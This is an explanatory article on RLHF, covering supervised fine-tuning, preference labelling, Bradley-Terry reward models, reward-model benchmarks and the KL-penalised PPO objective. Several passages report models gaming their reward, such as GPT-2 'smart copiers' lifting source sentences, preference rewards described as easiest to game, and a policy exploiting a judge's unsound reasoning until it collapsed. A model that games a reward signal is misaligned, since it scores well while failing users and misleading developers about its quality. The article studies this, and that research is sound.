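# RLHF with a reward model and PPO: how chat models are trained on human preferences, and the tools that do it

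## From a text predictor to a chat assistant

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. In the standard form, people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns from those comparisons to score any answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. OpenAI used RLHF to turn its text predictor GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which it announced in January 2022, and to make ChatGPT later that year. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, lists Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the later models trained with some version of it.

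### What a pretrained model does

Text enters and leaves a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that could come next. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get 0.9, with thousands of others sharing the remaining 0.1. To produce text, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text.

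In pretraining, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts the model's parameters (175 billion numbers in the largest GPT-3) to make the token that really came next more probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, present this as ordinary maximum likelihood. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, and training increases that product.

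Learning to predict text on this scale gives a model grammar, many facts and some reasoning, but not a tendency to answer questions. Lambert notes that a base model, which has had only pretraining, might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", since lists of questions are common in text. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, completed the sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, also gave Bush's name, added the dates of his two terms and stopped.

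*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, traces language models' failure to follow instructions to their training objective. Predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely, and a bigger model is not automatically better at following instructions. The mismatch affects content as well as format. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a post on its earlier work with summaries, says that a model trained to predict what a person would write may make up facts when it is unsure. The person would normally have had a fact to put there, so a confident statement is the likely continuation even when the model doesn't know the fact.

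### What supervised fine-tuning adds

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the model's training on better-chosen text. The developer collects prompts with good answers, which people write or, increasingly, other models generate. The developer then puts each conversation into a template with special markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model still learns to predict the next token, but only the answer's tokens count towards the training objective. After SFT, when a text ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the most probable continuation is an answer.

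The InstructGPT team had about 13,000 prompts for SFT. Lambert puts a good modern set at around a million, and *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used nine million examples. *Rufus-Air* describes SFT as the stage that builds most of the model's abilities, which later stages refine.

Lambert considers it settled that SFT alone is not enough, although many developers in 2023 thought it was the only stage they needed. The limits of imitation suggest why. Good examples are expensive, and many qualities that users care about, such as tone or tact, have no single correct answer for the model to copy. SFT also works only by raising the probability of the example, one token at a time, and never shows the model an answer to avoid. When it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) added that the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, whereas the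 example reflects what its human author knows. An example that states a fact the model didn't learn in pretraining therefore, in effect, teaches it to guess.

### Reinforcement learning in a few terms

Reinforcement learning works by trial and reward. Lambert introduces it with the example of a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random, but over many trials it learns to heat the room when it is cold, because that earns more points.

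The vocabulary carries over to chat models with little change. The *policy*, the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation, is the language model itself. An *action* is one token. An *episode* is one answer, from its first token to the marker that ends it. Engineers also call an answer sampled during training a *rollout*. The *reward* is a number for the finished answer. In the setup Ouyang and colleagues describe, the policy responds to a random customer prompt, the response gets its reward, and the episode ends. The answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so the problem lacks the long chains of consequences found in games or robotics. Some writers, including Lambert, therefore treat the whole answer as a single action. But PPO adjusts probabilities token by token, so it is more convenient to treat each token as an action.

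In the reinforcement learning stage, unlike in SFT, the model learns from its own answers, including its mistakes. A low reward makes an answer less likely in future, so training can discourage bad answers as well as encourage good ones.

### Why the reward comes from comparisons

For some tasks a program can supply the reward, by checking a sum against the known result or running code against tests. Nobody has such a program for judging a reply to someone who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation. A program could reward length, polite words, or the absence of hedging, but dreadful replies can score well on each of these. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), the paper from which the current method descends, makes the same point about robots. It is unclear how to write "scramble an egg" as a function of a robot's sensor readings, and a simple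 approximation will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula without being what the person who wrote it wanted.

People can still recognise a good answer, often one they could not have written themselves. Liu and colleagues give this as the main reason to collect judgements instead of more examples. Annotators could score each answer, say from one to five, but scales mean different things to different people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, reports that the harshest annotator's scores averaged 2.30 and the most generous annotator's 3.65, while the share of extreme scores ran from 10% for one annotator to 81% for another. When annotators chose between pairs instead, their rankings agreed better with the group's, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.92, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. The gain is modest and may not carry over from aesthetics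 to chat, but it fits an older line of work in psychology, which *Comparative Separation* (2026) traces to Thurstone's law of comparative judgment. Christiano and colleagues found comparisons easier than scores for people to provide "in some domains", and equally useful for learning what people preferred.

Choosing between two answers can still be hard. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) notes that two summaries often have different kinds of fault, so a labeller has to weigh, for example, an inaccuracy against an omission. Labellers who wanted to work quickly avoided this by choosing summaries that copied their sentences from the article.

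The other obstacle to using human judgement directly is the number of judgements required. In OpenAI's later summarisation work, the policy was trained on a million episodes, each of which needed a reward. People can judge only a small fraction of that many, so a model has to be trained to predict their judgements.

### The three stages and the four models

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model the format. The later stages also depend on this one, because people can only compare answers that the model actually produces, and reinforcement learning can only reinforce such answers.

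In the second stage, the developer trains the reward model. The developer samples two or more answers to each prompt, mostly from the fine-tuned model, and asks people which they prefer. The developer then takes a copy of the language model, replaces its final layer with one that outputs a single number instead of token probabilities, and trains it on these choices until preferred answers tend to get the higher number. The reward model can then score answers that no person has read.

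In the third stage, the fine-tuned model answers a further set of prompts, which need no human labels. The reward model scores each answer, and PPO slightly adjusts the model being trained, called the policy, to make the tokens of higher-scoring answers more probable and those of lower-scoring answers less probable. This cycle repeats many times, with the updated policy answering more prompts. Because the reward model only approximates what people prefer, the developer also subtracts a penalty from the reward as the policy moves away from the original fine-tuned model.

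Four models take part in this last stage. The starting points below are those of InstructGPT.

| Model | What it does | Where it starts | Does this stage change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy (also: actor) | Produces the answers | The SFT model | Yes |
| Reference model | Provides the probabilities against which to measure the policy's drift | The SFT model | No |
| Reward model | Scores each finished answer | The SFT model, after training on comparisons | No |
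| Critic (also: value model) | Predicts, at each token, the reward still to come | The reward model | Yes |

The critic predicts the score a response will receive. PPO uses this prediction as a baseline and reinforces whatever scores higher than predicted, so a high score on an easy prompt counts for little if the critic predicted it.

Developers usually go through the stages more than once. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can use comparisons of the latest policy's answers to train a new reward model, then use that model to train a new policy. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process in which teams keep revising the preference data, the reward models and the test prompts.

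### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Researchers had trained simple agents on human ratings for some years before Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled the idea up to deep neural networks in 2017. Their agents played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, which took three to five seconds on average. A network that learned to predict these choices supplied the reward. For most of the standard tasks, half an hour to five hours of human time was enough, with people judging less than 1% of what the agents did. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback, though nobody had a reward formula for one. These experiments used the algorithms A2C and TRPO, and researchers switched to PPO when they applied the method to language.

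That move came two years later, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The team used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and asked labellers to pick the best of four samples. With 5,000 of these choices, they trained the model to write more cheerful or more descriptive prose, and labellers preferred the results to plain GPT-2's 88% and 86% of the time, respectively. The method worked less well for summaries. After 60,000 choices, the models had become what the team called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source because the labellers' shortcut for judging summaries rewarded copying.

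Nisan Stiennon and colleagues returned to the problem in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), using Reddit posts. They collected comparisons in batches rather than continuously during training. They also kept in close contact with about 80 contractors and monitored throughout how well the contractors' judgements agreed with their own. Human judges preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from a 12-billion-parameter model that had only had supervised training. By then the procedure was recognisably the modern one, with supervised training followed by a reward model and PPO.

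InstructGPT applied RLHF to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's interface for developers. The paper's main finding was that labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full-size GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (27 January 2022), describes the release as the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. According to a footnote, the versions customers received were trained with a "similar but slightly different" method. ChatGPT followed in November. OpenAI reported using the same methods as for InstructGPT, with changes to the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both user and assistant, and later ranked alternative replies taken from their own chats with the model. The team repeated the process several times.

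### One stage among several

In early 2023, most of the interest in post-training, the work developers do on a model after pretraining, was in RLHF. Lambert now describes RLHF as one component of post-training, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which come from a check such as running a unit test or comparing the output with a known answer. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, Verma writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgement.

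The order of the stages has also changed. Tülu 3, from late 2024, still trained on preferences before verifiable rewards. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made verifiable rewards famous, used preference reward models only in a final, mixed stage. Amazon's Rufus-Air has eight stages and puts RLHF last, after reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use. Chang and colleagues explain that preference judgements on open-ended answers are the easiest reward to game, so they train the policy on them last and for the shortest time. They say that some of their conclusions rest on training experience rather than full controlled comparisons. Still, the *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence, in which a short RLHF phase for chat follows three stages spent almost entirely on checkable problems.

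These are all open models. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published their full training methods, and methods vary a good deal even among open models. Some of the largest, such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, are now built by training a separate specialist model for each domain, then combining the specialists' skills in one model.

How much a team needs a learned reward model depends on the tasks. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to use verifiable rewards wherever an objective check exists and a reward model for the remaining prompts. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Mellum 2 was trained without RLHF because every prompt in its training set had a programmatic check, and a reward model would only have added noise. Teams that do train on preferences may also replace PPO with a simpler method, such as GRPO,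 which needs no critic, or DPO, which needs no separate reward model.

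## Preference comparisons and the reward model

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to judge which of InstructGPT's answers were better. Ouyang and colleagues chose them with a screening test for people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. The contractors worked from detailed instructions and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the contractors labelling training data put helpfulness first, so the reward model learned to favour helpfulness. For the final evaluation, the researchers told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first instead.

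### Ranking several answers or choosing between two

InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 preference pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. A labeller reads the prompt only once to produce all of them.

For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta had annotators write a prompt and choose between two answers. It chose this format mainly to make the prompts as varied as possible. The two answers came from different versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness in the sampling. Annotators also rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better/unsure. Meta collected 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches, using the newest versions of the model as it went, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on kinds of answers missing from its training data. As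 the chat model improved, its answers became harder to tell apart, and the share of "negligibly better" votes rose.

Label quality also depends on the information and tools available to annotators. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured this at Skywork AI in *Skywork-Reward-V2* by adding new human-checked pairs to the training data of a reward model that averaged 71.0 across a set of benchmarks. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the average rose to 71.4. It rose to 72.1 when they also had notes on what the prompt called for, and to 74.2 with a full protocol that let them use search engines and chat models but left the final decision to them.

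### How often people agree

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. A separate group, whose judgements were not used for training, agreed on 77.3%. In OpenAI's earlier summarisation project, agreement was 72% among labellers and 73% among researchers. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because, as Ziegler and colleagues noted, many comparisons have no clear right answer, especially when the candidates are alike.

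The InstructGPT reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers who had supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues also split the labellers into five groups, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth. Its accuracy on the fifth group was 69.6%, so it had learned more than the habits of particular labellers.

An accuracy of 70% is better than it looks, because disagreement between labellers limits even a perfect reward model, one that always picks the answer most labellers prefer. If every pair splits labellers 84 to 16, two random labellers agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and the perfect model matches a random labeller 84% of the time. If instead 45% of pairs are obvious and the rest are toss-ups, labellers still agree about 73% of the time, but the perfect model also scores only about 73%. These are the two extremes, so with InstructGPT's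 level of agreement, the best possible accuracy was between 73% and 84%. Its actual reward model scored just below that range.

Results from Llama 2 suggest that many pairs are close to toss-ups. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of the "negligibly better" ones. The average, 63.2%, therefore depends on the mix of pairs as well as the model, so accuracies from different datasets are not comparable.

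Collecting more labels per pair helps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, taking the majority vote of three labellers raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones but still worth including, and dropping the labellers who agreed least with the researchers brought no improvement.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single number, the score, instead of token probabilities. The model represents the text so far as a list of numbers (4,096 of them in LLaMA 7B), and the output layer multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Software reads the score at the last token of the answer. The model's representation of a token can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's representation reflects the whole answer.

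People supply choices, however, and the model has to produce scores. The usual link between them is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each answer has a score r and that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all preference pairs:

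loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

For example, a user might write that they are panicking about tomorrow's presentation. Answer A reassures them and suggests rehearsing the first two minutes aloud, while answer B explains the physiology of stage fright. The annotator chooses A. If the reward model currently scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability that the annotator chooses A is 0.731, and the loss is 0.313. The table shows this case and two variations.

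| Score of A (chosen) | Score of B (rejected) | Difference | Probability of the choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |
| 11.5 | 10.5 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |

With the scores swapped, the loss is about four times as large. Training on a pair raises the preferred response's score and lowers the other's. The strength of this push is the size of the loss's derivative, which equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome (0.269 in the first row and 0.731 in the second). Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore have almost no effect.

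Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the predicted probability, but widening the gap between A and B from 1 to 2 would raise it from 0.731 to 0.881. Liu, Shi and Sun note that comparisons can identify only differences in reward, so a score of 1.5 is neither good nor bad in itself. Because training compares only answers to the same prompt, the model could add a different constant for each prompt without affecting the training loss. A higher score on one prompt than on another therefore need not mean a better answer. Developers often normalise the scores before reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted theirs so that the answers written by labellers averaged zero.

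### Practical choices in training

For InstructGPT, OpenAI started the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter SFT model and used that size even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. This saved a lot of computation, and training a reward model at the full size could be unstable. Meta started from checkpoints of the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy. Otherwise, it might reward invented facts that it couldn't recognise as false.

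The starting model also affects what the reward model is good at. For *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on the same data. Those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, judged mathematical answers better than 70-billion-parameter reward models built on Llama.

Reward models overfit easily, memorising the training pairs instead of learning what makes an answer better. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on the same answer up to eight times in a single pass over the data, which was enough to make it overfit. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, so that they contributed to one update. This also saved computation, because the model had to process each of the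 nine answers only once to score all 36 pairs.

Meta likewise stopped after one pass over the data because it found that longer training could cause overfitting. That limit became standard advice but is probably too strict. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on 18 combinations of base model and data, and in eight of them the best model had trained for two passes.

Llama 2 also made use of the strength ratings, by adding a margin m to the loss:

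loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

In the smaller of two versions that Meta tested, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the rest. If the annotator had marked answer A as significantly better, the difference of 1 in the example would only equal the margin. The loss would be 0.693 instead of 0.313, so training would keep pushing the scores apart for longer. The margin improved accuracy only slightly, from 79.1% to 80.4% on "significantly better" pairs and from 62.5% to 63.0% on average. Tripling the margin raised accuracy by another 0.3 points on the clearest pairs but lowered it by 0.7 points on the closest ones. It also pushed scores towards two extremes, which Meta flagged as a possible problem for PPO.

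### Disagreement, cycles and conflicting aims

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer has one underlying quality and that people's choices vary around it by chance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Diverging Preferences*, using two datasets in which several people had judged every pair. Annotators clearly disagreed about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the disputed pairs to find the causes. Mistakes in the answers, which one annotator may notice and another miss, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Length played a part in 38% and 44%, respectively. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, and annotators split between a reply of 356 words and one of 53. Another asked the model to pretend to be a database server. One answer described what the server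 could do and the other displayed a command prompt, both sensible readings of the request.

A Bradley-Terry model can represent divided opinion, because if half of people prefer each answer, the correct difference in scores is zero. But the trained models scored one answer above the other by about as much when annotators had split as when they had agreed, even if the training data included every annotator's vote and not just the majority's. A large Skywork reward model from 2024 gave the higher-scoring answer an average probability of being preferred of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.76 on pairs that most of them had called a tie.

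Zhang and colleagues responded with a reward model that predicts a distribution of scores for each answer. It was better than standard models at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This helps developers find the disputes, but they still have to decide which side the chat model should take. Identifying the different types of annotator behind a dataset is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot do this, and that it requires rankings of at least three answers. Rankings also save labellers' time.

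Cyclic preferences are a more basic difficulty, because no set of scores can represent them. For example, one annotator may prefer A to B to C, a second B to C to A, and a third C to A to B. Each annotator is consistent, yet two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. If A scores above B and B scores above C, then A must score above C, which contradicts the majority. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no such cycles. When three annotators rank three answers at random, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18. But the paper also proves that, under a broad family of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

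The theorem is sound, but its practical importance is less clear. A chat model can produce an enormous number of answers to any prompt, so there is almost certainly a preference cycle somewhere among them. But cycles may still be rare among the answers a policy is likely to produce, and ignoring them may do little harm.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, defend the method on different grounds. They argue that a reward model doesn't have to get the probabilities right as long as it puts answers in the right order. They show that Bradley-Terry training produces the right order, and that an ordinary classifier trained to tell winning answers from losing ones can too. This is a good reply to the complaint that human choices don't follow the logistic curve exactly, but it doesn't address cyclic preferences, which have no right order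 to recover. Correct order is enough to pick the best of several answers, but PPO also uses the sizes of the scores.

The alternative is to drop scores and predict the outcome of each comparison directly. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) does this by representing each answer as a vector, which allows for cycles, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) splits preferences into an ordinary ranking and a cyclic part. Without scores, the policy has nothing to maximise in the usual sense, so Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback trains two language models against each other, each to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's. Liu, Long and colleagues show that when no single answer beats all the others, the Nash solution is a mixture of answers, whereas standard RLHF without a penalty for drift tends towards a single one.

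Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict even for one annotator. Meta trained a separate reward model for each, and the Llama 2 paper gives two examples where their scores differ. A clear explanation of how Ponzi schemes work scored 0.98 for helpfulness and 0.21 for safety. A refusal to help someone sell cars that don't run scored 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for safety. On average, the helpfulness model beat the safety model by 7.0 points on helpfulness data, while the safety model led by only 1.7 points on safety data.

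More recent single-score models do well on both safety and usefulness, at least on tests where the right answer is clear. The best Skywork-Reward-V2 model in general release scores 96.7% on the safety part of RewardBench 2 and 98.4% on the part that tests whether an answer is relevant and useful. The main effect of using two scores is that the developer settles the hard cases by choosing how to combine the scores, instead of leaving them to annotators guided by their instructions. The developer can also change the balance without collecting new labels.

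### How good reward models are now

Developers test reward models on pairs or groups of answers in which one is known to be better. The first widely used benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), consists of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Leading models soon scored around 95%, but not all of the increase reflected better reward models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) recounts that Skywork found and removed 4,957 pairs in its own training data that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data, and that improvements above about 80% on RewardBench often brought no improvement on newer tests.

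RewardBench 2 is harder. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, and for most of them the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. A section called Ties has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well there, a model must score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring red to green. Models typically scored about 20 points lower than on the original. These were some of the leading results in 2025:

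| Model | Overall | Safety | Factuality | Ties | Maths | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.1 | 96.7 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 77.6 | 66.3 |
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 82.1 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 54.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 88.1 | 75.5 | 81.1 | 89.8 | 61.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 89.5 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 74.9 | 41.9 |

The weakest column concerns instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a short program can check but a learned score often misses.

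The model at the top has only 8 billion parameters and uses the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Liu, Zeng and colleagues attribute its lead to data. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people carefully checked a small set of pairs. The researchers trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and searched the pool for similar ones. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using the most similar human judgements as examples in the prompt. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which needed no human work, the reward models from the first stage checked the existing labels on the remaining pairs, and language models rejudged the pairs where the best reward model disagreed with the label.

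Their ablations, experiments that remove one ingredient at a time, support this explanation. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small starting set. In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. With about 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The researchers also trained on pairs their process had rejected, after swapping the winner and the loser. This raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average over seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many public labels were reversed.

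The success of the plain loss supports using Bradley-Terry in practice, but the evidence is limited. Most of these benchmarks contain only questions with a clear winner, so they don't test cases where people disagree for good reasons.

A year later, Skywork's reward model was still the main point of comparison for new methods. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) listed it with an average of 85.6 over three benchmarks, ahead of a 70-billion-parameter model at 74.0. Newer methods have beaten it on some tests. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses a language model to judge answers against learned lists of criteria, known as rubrics. It scored 81.9 on the precise instructions category of RewardBench 2, against 64.1 for Skywork's model, but 72.4 on safety, against 96.7. A hybrid method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines a rubric, an overall score and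 checks by a program. It had the best overall RewardBench 2 score among the systems compared, including Skywork's.

Benchmarks have also become more varied. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) lists separate tests for long documents, mathematics, images and the preferences of individual users.

### Reward models that write a judgement

The reward models described so far output a score with no explanation. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment of the answers and then a verdict, which software extracts from the text. The verdict may be a choice between two answers or a score for each. Some generative reward models are general chat models prompted to judge, and others are trained specifically as judges. Writing an assessment takes far more computation than producing one number, but it lets the model work through a calculation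 or check a list of requirements before deciding.

That makes the most difference where judging requires reasoning. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini at its highest effort scored 86.2% in 2025, against 80.0% for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. o3-mini got every coding pair right, against 78.6% for the Skywork model, but scored nine points lower on knowledge questions. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for long answers, with single-score models ahead overall and generative ones ahead on reasoning.

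A written judgement can also be inspected. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that many correct verdicts rested on bad reasons. In their example, a user has frozen during a presentation, and the judge rightly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. They measured how often this happened by having Gemini 3 Pro compare each judge's reasons with reference reasons. On pairs from RewardBench 2, the reasons did not match for 36.7% of the correct verdicts by RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and 20.1% of those by Qwen3-14B, a general model less than half its size. The rate was 3.4% for GPT-5 with reasoning and lowest for Gemini 3 Pro, at 1.7%, but the Gemini figure means little because Gemini also wrote the reference reasons.

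Training a judge model only on whether its verdicts were correct could make its reasons worse. When a 14-billion-parameter judge was trained this way, the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9% on another dataset. When the researchers rewarded the judge only if both its verdict and its reasons were right, the share fell to 29.2%, and the verdicts became slightly more accurate.

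### What benchmark scores predict

Developers want a reward model's benchmark score to predict how good the chat model will be after training. The score largely predicts performance in best-of-N sampling, where a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on a range of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it picked was 0.87.

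The link is much weaker for reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 different reward models, starting each run from the same 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 did about equally well, producing policies that scored close to the 60.3 the Tülu team had reached with DPO.

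The reward model's origin mattered more than its score. Results dropped sharply when it came from a different base model than the policy, or was trained on different kinds of prompts than PPO used, and some of the highest-scoring reward models did not improve the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the model itself. Their PPO experiments covered only one policy of one size, so the advice may not hold in every case.

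Generative reward models have the same problem. Lai and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, which have almost identical benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The researchers attribute the collapse to RRM-32B's unsound reasoning, which the policy could learn to exploit. That is plausible, although the two models may differ in other ways.

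Even a benchmark built to predict training results predicts them only weakly. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which covers individual users' preferences, compared its ranking of reward models with the ranking of the policies trained on them with PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37, and for two other benchmarks it was 0.14 and 0.03.

One reason for the gap is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same high score to all four answers in each group sampled from the policy. When training compares those answers, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge spread its scores further apart and produced the better policy. The diagnosis rests on only eight groups of answers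 per judge, but the mechanism is straightforward.

Fixed tests also use other models' answers, while the policy's own answers change as it trains. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measured a reward on the policy's answers during training, using an answer key that the reward model never saw. Across 25,600 answers, the reward's estimated probability of correctness was off by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. The average reward never rose above the policy's true accuracy. Open-ended chat has no answer key, so the equivalent check is to have people compare new answers from the current policy, as Meta did every week for Llama 2.

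## The training objective and its penalty for drift

In its reinforcement learning stage, RLHF maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer sampled from the policy π, r(x, y) is its score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert describes this penalty as the most popular way to restrain the policy as of 2026. Researchers have proposed many others, but these tend to disappear by the next generation of models.

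### What the penalty measures

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt it is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The KL divergence is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. For example, if a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.9 · log 1.8 + 0.1 · log 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

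Swapping the two models gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although engineers often call it one. The direction matters because the divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers. A policy that drops one of the two answers completely has a divergence of only 0.69, while a policy that always gives an answer to which the reference model assigned a one-in-a-million chance has a divergence of 13.8.

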